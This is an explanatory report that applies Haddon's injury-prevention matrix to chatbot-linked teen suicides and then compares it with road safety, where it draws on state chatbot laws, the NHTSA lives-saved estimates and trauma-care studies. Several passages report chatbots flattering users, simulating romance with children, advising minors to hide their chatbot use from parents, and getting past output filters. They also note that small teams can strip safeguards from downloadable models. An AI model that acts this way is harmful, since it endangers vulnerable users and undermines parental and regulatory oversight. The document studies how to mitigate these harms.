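Age limits are a form of strategy 5, separating the hazard from the host. Adam's Law requires companies either to determine each user's age or to treat everyone as a child. Phones will often supply the age, because another California law requires operating systems to ask for it at setup and pass an age bracket to each app (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). Companies need another method when no such signal is available, as often happens in a web browser. Eichen and Leong explain that the state's draft rules would accept age estimates from a face scan, government ID or a cryptographic check, but not the user's own statement of their age.

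Age limits require little effort from children once they are in place, but they don't protect adults, who also talk to chatbots about suicide. Adults in California rely on the general protocol that SB 243 requires and whatever safeguards the company provides voluntarily.

An output filter corresponds to strategy 6, a barrier between hazard and host. It blocks model output that looks dangerous, so it can protect the user even when training has failed. OpenAI uses filters, though some content has gotten past them. All twelve state laws require a related measure, detecting signs of risk in what the user writes. Detection helps only if it leads to a further step, such as a more careful reply or a referral, and many of its alarms will be false.

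Strategy 7 is to change the hazard's basic qualities, as highway engineers did with roadside poles that break away on impact. For a chatbot, this means removing features that make harmful replies more persuasive or the relationship harder to leave. Adam's Law targets flattery out of proportion to the context, romantic interest in a child, claims to be conscious, and advice to hide chatbot use from parents. On October 28, New York Governor Kathy Hochul also signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" companion features for minors, which starts on January 1, 2027. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) traces the same shift toward regulating design in the Oregon and Washington laws. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Gluck thinks several of New York's categories are so broad that it's unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and a violation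 begins.

The case for strategy 7 depends on a plausible mechanism. The families and OpenAI are disputing in court whether flattery or simulated intimacy contributed to any particular death.

### The user and the aftermath

Strategy 8, making the host more resistant, could include treatment for depression and lessons about how chatbots work and why they tend to agree with people. All twelve chatbot laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the laws otherwise contribute little here. Disclosure helps only if it changes how the user thinks or behaves, and the record of seat-belt buzzers is discouraging. Many users presumably already know that ChatGPT isn't a person. A more promising rule in Adam's Law requires companies to test, by 2028 and every two years after that, whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

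Crisis referral is the main example of strategy 9, which is to begin countering damage already done. All twelve laws require it. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon's law calls for companies to design those steps using clinical best practices. Referral is an active measure because the person in crisis still has to contact the service.

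When a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of a child's suicide or self-harm, Adam's Law also requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct way to reach 988, the US suicide and crisis line. A company can therefore comply without alerting anyone, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, writes that companies will have to alert parents, and *A Victory for Children*, a California Senate press release, describes the duty in much the same way. The 988 option can protect children who are in danger from their parents, and the law rules out any alert that would risk serious harm to the child. But making alerts optional weakens the measure that families might most expect to have. Alerts have also failed even where companies offer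 them, as Chakarian reported of ChatGPT, and the law does not require a person to read the conversation.

Strategy 10 is to stabilize, repair and rehabilitate, which would mean medical care after a suicide attempt, then therapy, and support for the family. The laws deal more with evidence and money. Once a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must inform a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could help investigators learn how chatbots cause harm, as crash investigations do for cars. Families can sue for actual damages, and public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that Oregon and Washington let individuals sue for statutory damages, which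 are set by law. New York's older 2025 law allows fines of up to $15,000 a day, and the money helps pay for suicide prevention programs, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

### The filled matrix

In the table below, P marks a passive measure and A marks an active one, which requires action by the user or the family. Italics mark entries that depend on families, schools or health services rather than on a company or a chatbot law.

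| Phase | Host | Vehicle: model | Vehicle: app | Physical and digital environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | *Treatment for depression (A); lessons about chatbots (A)*; AI disclosure (A) | Training to reply safely (P); no flattery or simulated romance (P) | Age estimation (P); daily time limit (P); memory and notifications off (P); detecting signs of risk (P) | Age signal from the phone (P); *phone outside the bedroom at night (A)* | Limits on what companies may offer children (P); risk assessments and audits (P); fines that deter (P) |
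| Event | *Closing the chat or telling someone (A)* | Changing course in mid-conversation (P) | Filter on replies (P); session limit (P) | *Someone nearby who notices (A)* | Laws requiring crisis protocols (P) |
| Post-event | Contacting 988 (A); *therapy (A)* | Correcting or withdrawing the version (P) | Direct link to 988 (A); parent alert (A); staff review (P); keeping records (P) | *Means of suicide out of reach (A); emergency care nearby (P)* | *A parent or friend who acts (A)*; lawsuits and damages (A) |

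Some of these labels are debatable. A parent alert requires no action from the teenager at the moment of danger, but it is marked active because someone has to link the accounts beforehand and a parent has to respond.

Every countermeasure in the host column is active, and the passive ones are mostly in the two vehicle columns. Haddon would have expected this, and it's a good reason to start with the vehicle. However, some of the measures in the vehicle columns are not yet in force. In December 2026, a 16-year-old in California has SB 243's protocol, the disclosure, the break reminders and whatever the company chooses to add, but not yet the time limits or the ban on simulated romance.

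Three cells still have only weak countermeasures. The host cell during the event relies on a person in distress to recognize a bad conversation and leave it. The physical environment cell in the same row relies on someone happening to be nearby, and these conversations are usually private. A phone maker could add a crisis button that works in any app, but this would also be an active countermeasure because the person would have to press it. The third is the model cell after the event, since correcting the model helps later users but does little for the person already harmed.

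### Recalling a chatbot

Withdrawing a product is a much stronger measure than most of those in the table. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026), a policy brief, proposes treating companion bots as a public health problem, with recalls like those for cars and drugs. It identifies three layers of harm: missing guardrails, addictive design, and disruption of children's social skills. Most laws address only the first. Proposals to keep minors off companion bots would address all three, but people resist them because they see them as bans. The brief argues that these bans amount to recalls, because they take an unsafe product off the market until its maker redesigns it and proves it is safe.

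The brief's best argument is that a company that makes its bot less engaging for safety's sake loses users to one that doesn't, which discourages any company from going first. A rule that applies to every company removes that disadvantage. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, and the brief argues that the power to order a recall matters mainly because of how companies behave when they know a regulator has it.

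A recall belongs in the social environment column and, like a corrected model, in both the post-event and pre-event rows. Recalling software would be quicker than recalling cars, since a company can withdraw a version from its own service without asking owners to visit a dealer.

In 2025, before the brief was published, Newsom raised one objection when he vetoed AB 1064, an earlier California chatbot bill. In the part of his message reprinted in an analysis by the California Legislature, he called the interactions the bill targeted abhorrent, but did not want to "effectively ban" the technology for young people, who will need to know how to use it. The brief's answer is that the proposed bans cover only bots that simulate human companionship, and only for children. But companion bots are hard to distinguish from general chatbots. Brookings' earlier article *Why AI companions need public health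 regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI as offering companion features, so a recall could take away the chatbot a student uses for homework. Removing only the companion features would be better, if companies can separate them from the rest.

Evidence is a harder problem, because the brief treats the harm as established while the 2025 article acknowledges that studies of companion bots are only starting to appear. Shifting the burden of proof to companies avoids this problem, but a regulator must then decide what counts as proof. For example, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 fell short of OpenAI's guidelines in 9% of a set of deliberately difficult conversations. The regulator would have to decide whether 9% is acceptable, and repeat the assessment for every significant update. Approval takes about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device,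 according to the 2025 article, and chatbots change far faster than that.

Cost is another objection. According to a California Assembly analysis, the American Innovators Network argued that the state's 2026 legislation would fall disproportionately on startups, and mandatory approval before launch would presumably cost them more. In the same analysis, the Children's Advocacy Institute thought the bill too weak. Adam's Law exempts companies with under $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032. Unlike a car recall, a bot recall could also hurt users who have come to depend on the product and lose it overnight.

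New York's new law already allows a chatbot to be shut down as a penalty, but only after the state sues the company and proves a violation.

### Coverage of the 831 mitigations

The chatbot matrix drew heavily on state laws, and other sources can show whether its gaps are peculiar to those laws. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led scan, extracted 831 measures from 13 widely discussed documents, including government guidance, draft standards and academic reports. It sorted 815 of them into four categories (governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability) and 23 subcategories.

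The table below places each subcategory in the row and column where its measures would mostly take effect in the chatbot case, and gives the number of measures in each subcategory. Saeri and colleagues did not sort the subcategories this way.

| Phase | Vehicle (model and app) | Social environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Testing and auditing 127; data governance 57; model safety engineering 38; model and infrastructure security 32; access management 23; model alignment 9; staged deployment 8 | Risk management 125; risk disclosure 44; system documentation 37; board oversight 35; safety decision frameworks 31; societal impact assessment 28; governance disclosure 24; third-party access 19; whistleblower protection 10; conflict-of-interest protections 8 |
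| Event | Post-deployment monitoring 50; content safety controls 22 | None |
| Post-event | Incident response and recovery 30 | Incident reporting 30; user rights and recourse 19 |

The remaining subcategory, environmental impact, has 11 measures, such as cutting carbon emissions, and has no place in this event. The host and physical environment columns are missing because no subcategory belongs there. About 80% of the measures fall in the pre-event row, 9% in the event row and 10% in the post-event row. (The published subcategory counts add up to 817, two more than the stated total, which makes no difference to these shares.)

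Sorting whole subcategories at a time is crude. Some safety engineering acts during a conversation, and moving all of it to the event row would raise that row's share to about 13%. Counting monitoring in the event row is generous, though, since a reviewer may read a conversation days later. Moving either one would not change the overall pattern. Risk management, the largest entry in the social environment column, is also the vaguest. Saeri and colleagues found that the documents use the term for many different activities. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that they cite, 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice.

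The imbalance comes partly from the choice of documents, which mostly address companies that build the most advanced AI. Saeri and colleagues note that users, regulators and affected communities get less attention. They also left out measures for particular sectors or uses, so a hospital's guidance on suicide prevention would not have appeared. A low count doesn't mean that a measure is unimportant or rare in practice. Model alignment and model safety engineering, the subcategories closest to training a chatbot's replies, together contain under 6% of the measures, yet that training has the best numbers in the chatbot case.

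Even so, the state laws have many measures in the post-event row, such as crisis referral, notice to parents and damages, where the 13 documents have few. A company that worked only from the documents would have detailed plans for oversight and testing but might have little to offer the user after a bad conversation. Both the laws and the documents have almost no pre-event measures in the host column. Many of the measures in the scan also don't specify which risk they address. A Haddon matrix avoids that problem because the planner has to choose an event first.

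### Avoidance, defence and remedy

The framework in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) comes close to Haddon's rows. It traces AI harms through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. *Avoidance* makes the potentially harmful use less likely, *defence* reduces the initial harm if that use occurs, and *remedy* reduces the wider impact if the initial harm occurs. Against AI-made election propaganda, for example, the paper's suggestions include criminalizing election interference (avoidance), tools that detect AI content (defence) and, in extreme cases, rerunning the election (remedy).

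These correspond roughly to pre-event, event and post-event, and Bernardi and colleagues, like Haddon, place measures by when they take effect. They count punishment as avoidance even though it comes after the harm, because its main value is deterring the next offender. They also have the same difficulty defining the event. They acknowledge that when nobody intends the harm, as in the chatbot case, the choice of "initial harm" is more open to stipulation.

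The main difference is in which columns the terms cover. Bernardi and colleagues apply avoidance, defence and remedy only to *adaptation*, meaning changes in society that reduce harm from a given AI capability once it has spread. They classify safer training, output filters and limits on access as *capability-modifying* measures, which act earlier, on what companies develop and who can use it. Leaving out these measures removes nearly everything in the two vehicle columns of the chatbot matrix. The three terms therefore divide the host and environment columns by phase, and a planner who used only them would miss most of the passive measures.

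Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement work on the systems themselves, and they argue that society will need more adaptation as AI becomes cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from many downloadable models. A change to ChatGPT reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, which no school program could do. But filters and safety training don't protect a teenager who runs a downloaded model with its safeguards removed, and no company can recall that copy. That leaves mostly the host and environment entries to protect the teenager, and most of those are active measures.

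## Vehicle safety standards: lives saved in each phase

Nobody can yet say how many people any entry in the chatbot matrix has protected. An estimate exists for cars, at least for the vehicle column, because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been evaluating its safety standards against real crashes since 1975. NHTSA, which grew out of the agency Haddon ran in the 1960s, had published 82 of these evaluations by 2015.

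### Standards numbered by phase

The numbering of NHTSA's standards roughly follows the rows of the matrix. The 100 series covers crash avoidance, such as brakes, lights and stability control. The 200 series covers crashworthiness, including seat belts, air bags, door locks and roof strength. The 300 series covers hazards after the crash, chiefly fires from leaking fuel.

A stronger fuel system could arguably go in the event row, since it keeps fuel from spilling during the impact. It is in the post-event row here because the harm it prevents is the fire that follows.

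### Kahane's method

The most detailed count is in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015) by Charles Kahane, a former NHTSA analyst. He covered cars and light trucks (pickups, SUVs and vans) from 1960 to 2012, and worked in two stages.

Estimates of lives saved start with each technology's effectiveness, the percentage by which it reduces deaths where it is present and used. To measure this, NHTSA's analysts usually compared vehicles of the same model built just before and just after the technology was added. They used control groups and other statistical methods to account for other differences. Each estimate therefore measures what the technology adds to the features the car already had.

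Kahane then combined these estimates. His example starts with 1,000 unbelted drivers killed in frontal crashes between vehicles. Their cars have 1960 technology, with rigid steering columns and no air bags. The table adds three technologies in the order carmakers introduced them.

| Technology added | Reduction in the remaining deaths | Deaths left | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 | |
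| Steering column that absorbs energy | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Three-point seat belt, worn | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Frontal air bag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

Each percentage applies only to the deaths that the earlier technologies did not prevent, so the air bag saves 129 people (25.3% of the remaining 510) rather than 253. Together the three technologies save 619.

The real calculation runs backward, because the records contain only the people who died, in the cars they were driving. It begins with the 381 deaths and removes the technologies one at a time, newest first. If a technology cuts deaths by a share *e*, and *D* people died despite its protection, it saved *D* × *e* / (1 − *e*) lives. For the air bag that is 381 × 0.253 / 0.747, or 129. Removing the air bags raises deaths to 510, removing the belts raises them to 879, and putting back the rigid columns raises them to 1,000. Kahane did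 this with the national census of fatal crashes, which starts in 1975, and extended the model back to 1960.

No one can identify the 129 people. Kahane, in a conference paper with the same title, calls this part of the method "a leap of faith". If 100 belted people die in a type of crash where belts are 50% effective, the model assumes that another 100 belted people survived equally dangerous crashes. The assumption seems reasonable as long as the effectiveness estimates are right, and follow-up studies found that the estimates stayed quite stable for belts, frontal air bags and stability control.

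The order in which the model removes the technologies doesn't change the total number of lives saved, but it does change how many are credited to each technology. If air bags had come first and belts last, and the three percentages stayed the same in any order (a simplification), air bags would get credit for 253 of the 619 lives and belts for about 276.

This also explains why NHTSA has two figures for lives saved by belts in 2012. Its official estimate is 12,174, the number of additional people who would have died if nobody had worn a belt but cars had otherwise stayed the same. Kahane's estimate is 15,485 because he assumes cars had no other safety technologies either, which leaves more deaths for belts to prevent. His figures are better for comparing technologies, and the official ones are better for judging what belts do in today's cars.

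### Results for 2012

Kahane estimates that these technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. The annual figure rose from 115 in 1960, when a few people wore lap belts, to 27,621 in 2012. The table below breaks down the 2012 figure by series. The totals and shares come from adding up Kahane's estimates for individual technologies.

| Series and phase | Lives saved in 2012, by technology | Total | Share |
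|---|---|---|---|
| 100: pre-event | Stability control 1,362; better brakes 482; reflective tape on heavy trailers 161 | 2,005 | 7.3% |
| 200: event | Seat belts 15,485; frontal air bags 2,930; energy-absorbing steering columns 2,407; side-impact protection 1,512; padded interiors 1,350; door locks 1,127; child seats 357; windshield bonding 271; roof strength 122; rollover curtains 43 | 25,604 | 92.7% |
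| 300: post-event | Fuel systems that survive a rear impact 9 | 9 | 0.03% |

(The rows add up to three fewer than the published total because of rounding.)

The event row accounts for the most lives saved, and it would even without seat belts. The other crashworthiness features saved about 10,100 people, five times as many as all the crash-avoidance features together. By contrast, about 80% of the AI safety measures in the MIT-led scan of 13 documents fell in the pre-event row. The two percentages count different things (lives saved and measures on paper), so they can't show that AI developers have their priorities wrong, but they do show that a row with few entries can matter more than any other.

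The comparison is also biased against crash avoidance. Kahane's baseline is a car from around 1960, which already had brakes, headlights and a horn, so the model counts only the lives saved by later improvements. It also leaves out any technology without a statistically significant effect on deaths, which may exclude features that prevent minor collisions.

The figure of nine lives saved in the post-event row also needs careful interpretation. All nine come from a single change, a tougher rear-impact test that NHTSA phased in during the 2000s. Most of what keeps people alive after a crash happens outside the car, in ambulances and hospitals.

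### Belts and belt laws

Seat belts accounted for 56% of the lives saved in 2012. This seems to conflict with Haddon's preference for passive measures, because a manual belt works only if the occupant fastens it. Air bags, which are passive, saved about a fifth as many people that year, although more than nine in ten vehicles on the road had at least one front air bag.

Belts were in most cars long before most people wore them. Kahane's estimate of lives saved reached about 4,000 a year in 1978, then stayed near that level for six years as belt use fell. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards), put belt use at under 15% in 1983. At that rate of use, belts prevent few deaths overall, even though wearing one cuts a driver's risk of death in frontal crashes by 42%.

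As states began requiring seat belt use, the number of lives saved by all vehicle technologies rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988. This was the only abrupt change in the record. Other technologies spread slowly as new cars replaced old ones, but belt laws led people to use belts that had gone unused for years in millions of cars. The 2024 figures show a similar pattern, with lives saved by crashworthiness features rising from about 4,500 to 10,900 between 1984 and 1988, while lives saved by crash-avoidance features rose only from 360 to 450.

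Deaths in cars and light trucks rose from 30,177 to 34,245 over the same four years. According to the model, they would have risen much more, from about 34,900 to 45,500, if cars had still had 1960 technology and nobody had worn a belt. A planner watching only the death toll could therefore have wrongly concluded that the laws had failed. The model's estimate depends on investigators having correctly recorded whether the people who died were wearing belts. NHTSA has long believed they did, because the records agree with surveys of belt use on the road.

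The 15,485 lives saved by seat belts belong to several cells of the matrix. The belt is part of the vehicle, wearing it belongs to the host, and the law that got people to wear it belongs to the social environment. Each depended on the others; publicity and buzzers alone had done little to increase belt use. Parent alerts for chatbots also depend on measures in other cells.

### Air bags and other passive protection

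Passive measures still protect people whom belts miss. The best evidence comes from Haddon's old employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which has published crash-test ratings since 1995. The ratings run from good to poor, and carmakers redesign their cars to score better. In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) compared death rates in vehicles with good and lower ratings. They estimated that 48,352 more people would have died between 1999 and 2024 if the share of vehicles with good ratings had stayed where it was when each test began.

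More than half of those people, about 26,900, were not wearing seat belts. In the oldest frontal test, a good rating was associated with 19% fewer deaths among belted occupants and 44% fewer among unbelted ones. Haddon's case for passive measures predicts this kind of result.

The institute was evaluating its own program, using a fairly simple comparison of death rates per registered vehicle. People who buy highly rated cars may be more careful in other ways. They do wear belts more often, and when Schumacher and colleagues analyzed belted and unbelted occupants separately, their estimate dropped by about 4,600 lives. The researchers did not adjust for the driver's age or sex, though their results were broadly in line with earlier studies that did. The 48,352 figure also shouldn't be added to NHTSA's totals, since both may count some of the same improvements.

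Passive measures can create new hazards. Frontal air bags, especially designs from before 2007, can injure children aged 12 or younger in the front seat. The remedy combined better air bags with an active measure, which was for parents to put children in the back seat.

### The total through 2019

Simons and colleagues extended the count to 2019, using updated estimates by Kahane and Simons. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives their total as more than 860,000 deaths prevented since 1968, including about 40,000 in 2019.

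The announcement credits the standards with all the lives saved, but in the study behind it, Simons and colleagues attribute 552,174 of them, or 64%, to the standards and the rest to features that manufacturers installed voluntarily. Even this division is imprecise, because some companies presumably installed a feature early when they saw a rule coming.

The study's appendix gives separate figures for crash avoidance and crashworthiness, and combines the 200 and 300 series under crashworthiness. In total over the 52 years, crash avoidance saved about 52,600 lives (6.1%) and crashworthiness about 808,300 (93.9%). The balance has been shifting, though, as the selected years below show.

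| Year | Crash avoidance | Crashworthiness | Avoidance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 360 | 4,509 | 7.4% |
| 1988 | 450 | 10,880 | 4.0% |
| 2000 | 575 | 21,671 | 2.6% |
| 2012 | 2,016 | 25,860 | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 5,369 | 34,731 | 13.4% |

Belt laws reduced crash avoidance's share of lives saved by making crashworthiness much more effective. That share began to recover in the 2000s, mainly because of electronic stability control. This system detects when a vehicle is about to lose its grip on the road, then brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to help the driver stay on course. It is passive and prevents the crash altogether. Manufacturers adopted it quickly in light trucks, which tend to roll over, and NHTSA required it in all new cars and light trucks by the 2012 model year. In 2012 it saved 1,362 people, although only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had it. By 2019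 most vehicles had it.

Death counts also understate the value of crash avoidance, which prevents vehicle damage and traffic delays that belts and air bags do not. Simons and colleagues estimate that crash-avoidance features kept about 3.8 million vehicles out of damage-only crashes in 2019. They attribute 13% of the lives saved to crash avoidance, but 21% of the dollar value of all benefits, including preventing injuries and lost quality of life.

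Crash avoidance was poor value for a long time. In 1990, it accounted for 40% of what consumers paid for safety features but only 10% of the benefits, mainly because of the antilock brakes that carmakers were voluntarily adding to light trucks. These brakes were expensive and prevented few injuries, but they later became a component of stability control, and by 2019 crash avoidance accounted for 34% of the cost and 21% of the benefits. These ratios are only a rough guide to what a new feature is worth, because they compare one year's spending with benefits that come mostly from cars sold earlier. Still, anyone who judged the crash-avoidance cell by its 1990 results would probably have given up on it too early.

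### Automatic emergency braking

The next feature that might change the balance is automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision. Kahane's list for 2012 has no entry for it. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) describes mounting research that vehicle safety technologies as a group are reducing crashes and insurance claims. It also reports NHTSA's estimate that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, 6.7% fewer than the year before. The death rate, 1.10 per 100 million miles driven, was the second lowest on record. Neither finding is an estimate of lives saved by emergency braking, since claims may fall because there are fewer minor collisions, and national deaths can fall in one year for many reasons.

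Emergency braking can also fall in either of two rows. If the car stops in time, the measure belongs to the pre-event phase. If the car only slows from 40 miles per hour to 20 before hitting something, the crash still happens, but with a quarter of the energy, so the braking acts like a crashworthiness feature. A count that gave all the credit to crash avoidance would hide this second effect.

The strongest reason to expect more from crash avoidance is that it protects people outside the car. Of the 27,621 lives saved in Kahane's estimate for 2012, only 103 were those of pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. More than 7,000 pedestrians die on US roads each year, according to Axios, and no belt or air bag will help them. The U.S. Department of Transportation makes the same argument, noting that people outside vehicles have become a larger share of those killed. If the matrix took a pedestrian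 as the host, most of the largest entries in the vehicle column would disappear.

### What the model leaves out

Kahane's model covers only the vehicle column of the Haddon matrix. It doesn't count lives saved by programs aimed at drivers, such as those against drunk driving, except where they increased seat belt use. It also leaves out the effects of safer roads, better medical care, motorcycle helmets, and shifts between large and small cars.

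The estimate also assumes that nothing else would have changed. If cars had stayed as dangerous as they were in 1960 while people drove more miles, deaths in cars and light trucks would have passed 61,000 in 2005. Kahane doubts that the public would have tolerated this. People might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, bought different vehicles or stayed home on weekend nights, in which case some of the 613,501 would have lived anyway. The figure is best read as the difference in deaths between real cars and 1960 cars on the same roads with the same drivers.

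Kahane also calculated how much vehicle technology and belt use contributed to the overall improvement. Between 1960 and 2012, deaths per mile driven in cars and light trucks fell by 81%, to 19% of the 1960 rate. These two factors together reduced the risk to 44% of its 1960 level. Dividing 0.19 by 0.44 gives 0.43, so all other causes must have reduced it to about 43%. By this measure, vehicle technology and belt use contributed about as much as everything else combined.

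Most of the decline in risk from causes other than vehicle safety came between 1965 and 1975, before many cars had the new safety features. From 1983 to 2012, the vehicle part of the risk fell by about half, from 87 to 44 on a scale where the starting level is 100, while the part from other causes fell only from 51 to 43. These other causes include both deliberate measures, such as new interstate highways, and changes unrelated to safety efforts, such as baby boomers growing out of their most dangerous driving years.

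## Drivers, roads and emergency care: what else cut deaths

Kahane estimates that causes outside the vehicle lowered the US death rate about as much as safer vehicles and seat belts did. Their effects are harder to measure because a campaign against drunk driving has no clear starting date and reaches everyone at once, whereas a new air bag arrives in a known model year. The numbers for the rest of the road matrix are therefore rougher.

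### Drivers

Governments began with education. *Road manslaughter—or just the cost of progress?* describes the early assumption that drivers and pedestrians lacked knowledge and skill, which led to training, testing and licensing. Education on its own has a poor record. A review by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical trials, found no evidence that driver education in high schools reduced crashes. It led teenagers to get their licenses sooner, which put more of them on the road.

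*SUNflower* (Koornstra, Lynam and colleagues, 2002) compared Sweden, Britain and the Netherlands, which then had Europe's best road-safety records. It concluded that education, training and publicity, excluding campaigns on seat belts and drink-driving, may have cut deaths among car occupants by only around 5% between 1980 and 2000.

Alcohol laws did better. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2016) credits the US drinking age of 21 with saving 537 lives that year, compared with 1,772 for motorcycle helmets and 13,941 for seat belts. Saving 537 lives is a respectable result for a law that affects only a few years of each driver's life.

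Drink-driving policy reaches drivers of all ages. In Britain, deaths linked to drink-driving fell from 1,450 in 1980 to 530 in 2000. Because road deaths of every kind were falling, Koornstra and colleagues did not credit the policy with the whole drop. They used the fall in the share of road deaths that involved alcohol, from about 24% to 15.5%. Applying that difference to the 6,010 people who died on British roads in 1980 gives an estimate of about 500 lives saved.

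Sweden has the lowest legal alcohol limit of the three countries and Britain the highest. In 2000, 14% of the drivers killed in Sweden had more than 0.1% alcohol in their blood, compared with an estimated 17% in the Netherlands and 20% in Britain. This order is consistent with stricter limits working, but three countries is a small sample, and they also differ in policing, penalties and presumably drinking habits.

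The best evidence on enforcement comes from a study of more than 10 million people over 11 years. HealthDay's *Traffic Tickets Save Lives* (2003) reports that each traffic conviction cut the risk of a fatal crash by 35% over the following month. For drivers who had been in fatal crashes, the researchers compared convictions in the month before the crash with convictions in a comparable month when they had not crashed. If tickets did nothing, convictions should have been equally common in both. Comparing drivers with themselves removes lasting differences between careful and reckless people. Some of the effect may come from convicted drivers driving less. The effect also faded within a few months, so police have to keep handing out tickets.

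Graduated licensing lets a teenager drive first with a supervising adult, then alone but with limits on night driving and young passengers, and only later without restrictions. These rules work mainly by keeping beginners out of the most dangerous situations. In a 2011 study of US states, Scott Masten and colleagues found that the stronger programs were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds, which a study of 16-year-olds alone would have missed. One likely reason for the increase is that some teenagers waited until 18, when the restrictions no longer applied, and then started driving with less practice.

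### Roads and speed

Motorways are the safest roads although they carry the fastest traffic. Koornstra and colleagues put the risk of death per kilometer at almost five times lower than on other roads. A motorway keeps opposing lanes apart and has no pedestrians or crossings, which is an example of Haddon's strategy of separating the hazard from the host. The growth in motorways' share of traffic between 1980 and 2000 saved about 230 lives in Britain and 165 in the Netherlands.

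Roundabouts change the kind of crash that happens rather than separating traffic. At an ordinary junction, a driver who runs a red light can hit the side of another car at full speed. At a roundabout, everyone has to slow down and cars meet at a shallow angle, so a similar mistake leads to a crash with much less energy. When Bhagwant Persaud and colleagues studied about two dozen US junctions converted to roundabouts, they found roughly 40% fewer crashes and nearly 80% fewer crashes with injuries. Koornstra and colleagues name Britain's many roundabouts as one possible reason its car occupants had the lowest risk of the three countries.

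Cheap local changes also helped. British councils treated sites with bad crash records, and Koornstra and colleagues credit this work with saving 285 lives, compared with 25 in the Netherlands. Zones limited to 30 km/h (about 19 mph) saved more lives in the Netherlands, 48 compared with 12 in Britain.

These results seem to contradict *Traffic fatalities and injuries* (2003), which followed all 50 US states for 14 years and strongly rejected the hypothesis that better infrastructure had reduced total deaths and injuries. An older population, belt use, less drinking and better medical technology explained much of the decline. The two findings can probably both be right, because they concern different kinds of improvement. American road improvements have often meant more and wider lanes, which encourage faster driving, while roundabouts and 30 km/h zones slow drivers down.

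Speed matters in two ways. A faster driver has less time to avoid a crash and hits harder if one happens. Göran Nilsson, one of the SUNflower researchers, put the two effects together in a simple formula known as the power model:

deaths after ÷ deaths before = (average speed after ÷ average speed before)⁴

If average speed falls by 5%, deaths should fall by about 19%, because 0.95⁴ is about 0.81. The exponent of 4 is empirical and comes from fitting data on roads where speeds changed. Rune Elvik reanalyzed the evidence in 2009 and estimated the exponent at about 4.6 on rural roads and motorways and about 3 in towns, though the estimate for towns was very uncertain.

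Davis's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety* puts a pedestrian's risk of bodily injury at under 10% when hit by a car travelling below 30 km/h and about 50% at 45 km/h. These figures make sense only as risks of death, since a person hit by a car at 30 km/h will usually be hurt. Even as risks of death they are probably too high, because early samples contained too many severe cases. Later American work that corrected for this put a 50% risk of death near 68 km/h. Both sets of estimates rise steeply with speed, which is what matters for setting a speed limit.

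Speeding was a factor in 29% of US road deaths in 2024, according to Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists*. A Cochrane review found 11% to 44% fewer fatal and serious crashes near speed cameras. The range is wide because many of the studies were weak, and officials tend to put cameras where crashes have recently been bad, places that often improve anyway.

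### Emergency care

Kahane's count leaves out ambulances and hospitals. The main US evidence on them is *A national evaluation of the effect of trauma-center care on mortality* (MacKenzie and colleagues, 2006). It compared 18 hospitals that had a level 1 trauma center, which keeps surgeons and specialists ready at all hours, with 51 that had no trauma center. The hospitals were in 14 states, and the patients were adults up to age 84 with moderate to severe injuries.

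Ambulances tend to take the worst cases to trauma centers, so a raw comparison would make those centers look bad. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the study found that 7.6% died in hospital at trauma centers and 9.5% elsewhere. Within a year of the injury, 10.4% and 13.8% had died, a difference of about 34 deaths per 1,000 patients. Most of the benefit went to the severely injured.

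*Comparison of survival outcomes among older adults with major trauma* points out that MacKenzie and colleagues found no difference for older adults and left out patients who died within 30 minutes of arrival, when a good trauma team might help most. Their result covers injuries of all kinds, so it can't be turned into a number of crash deaths prevented. Hospitals can't help people who die at the roadside, but NHTSA is supporting programs that let ambulance crews give blood before patients reach hospital. It cites research in which this cut deaths among patients with severe bleeding by 37%.

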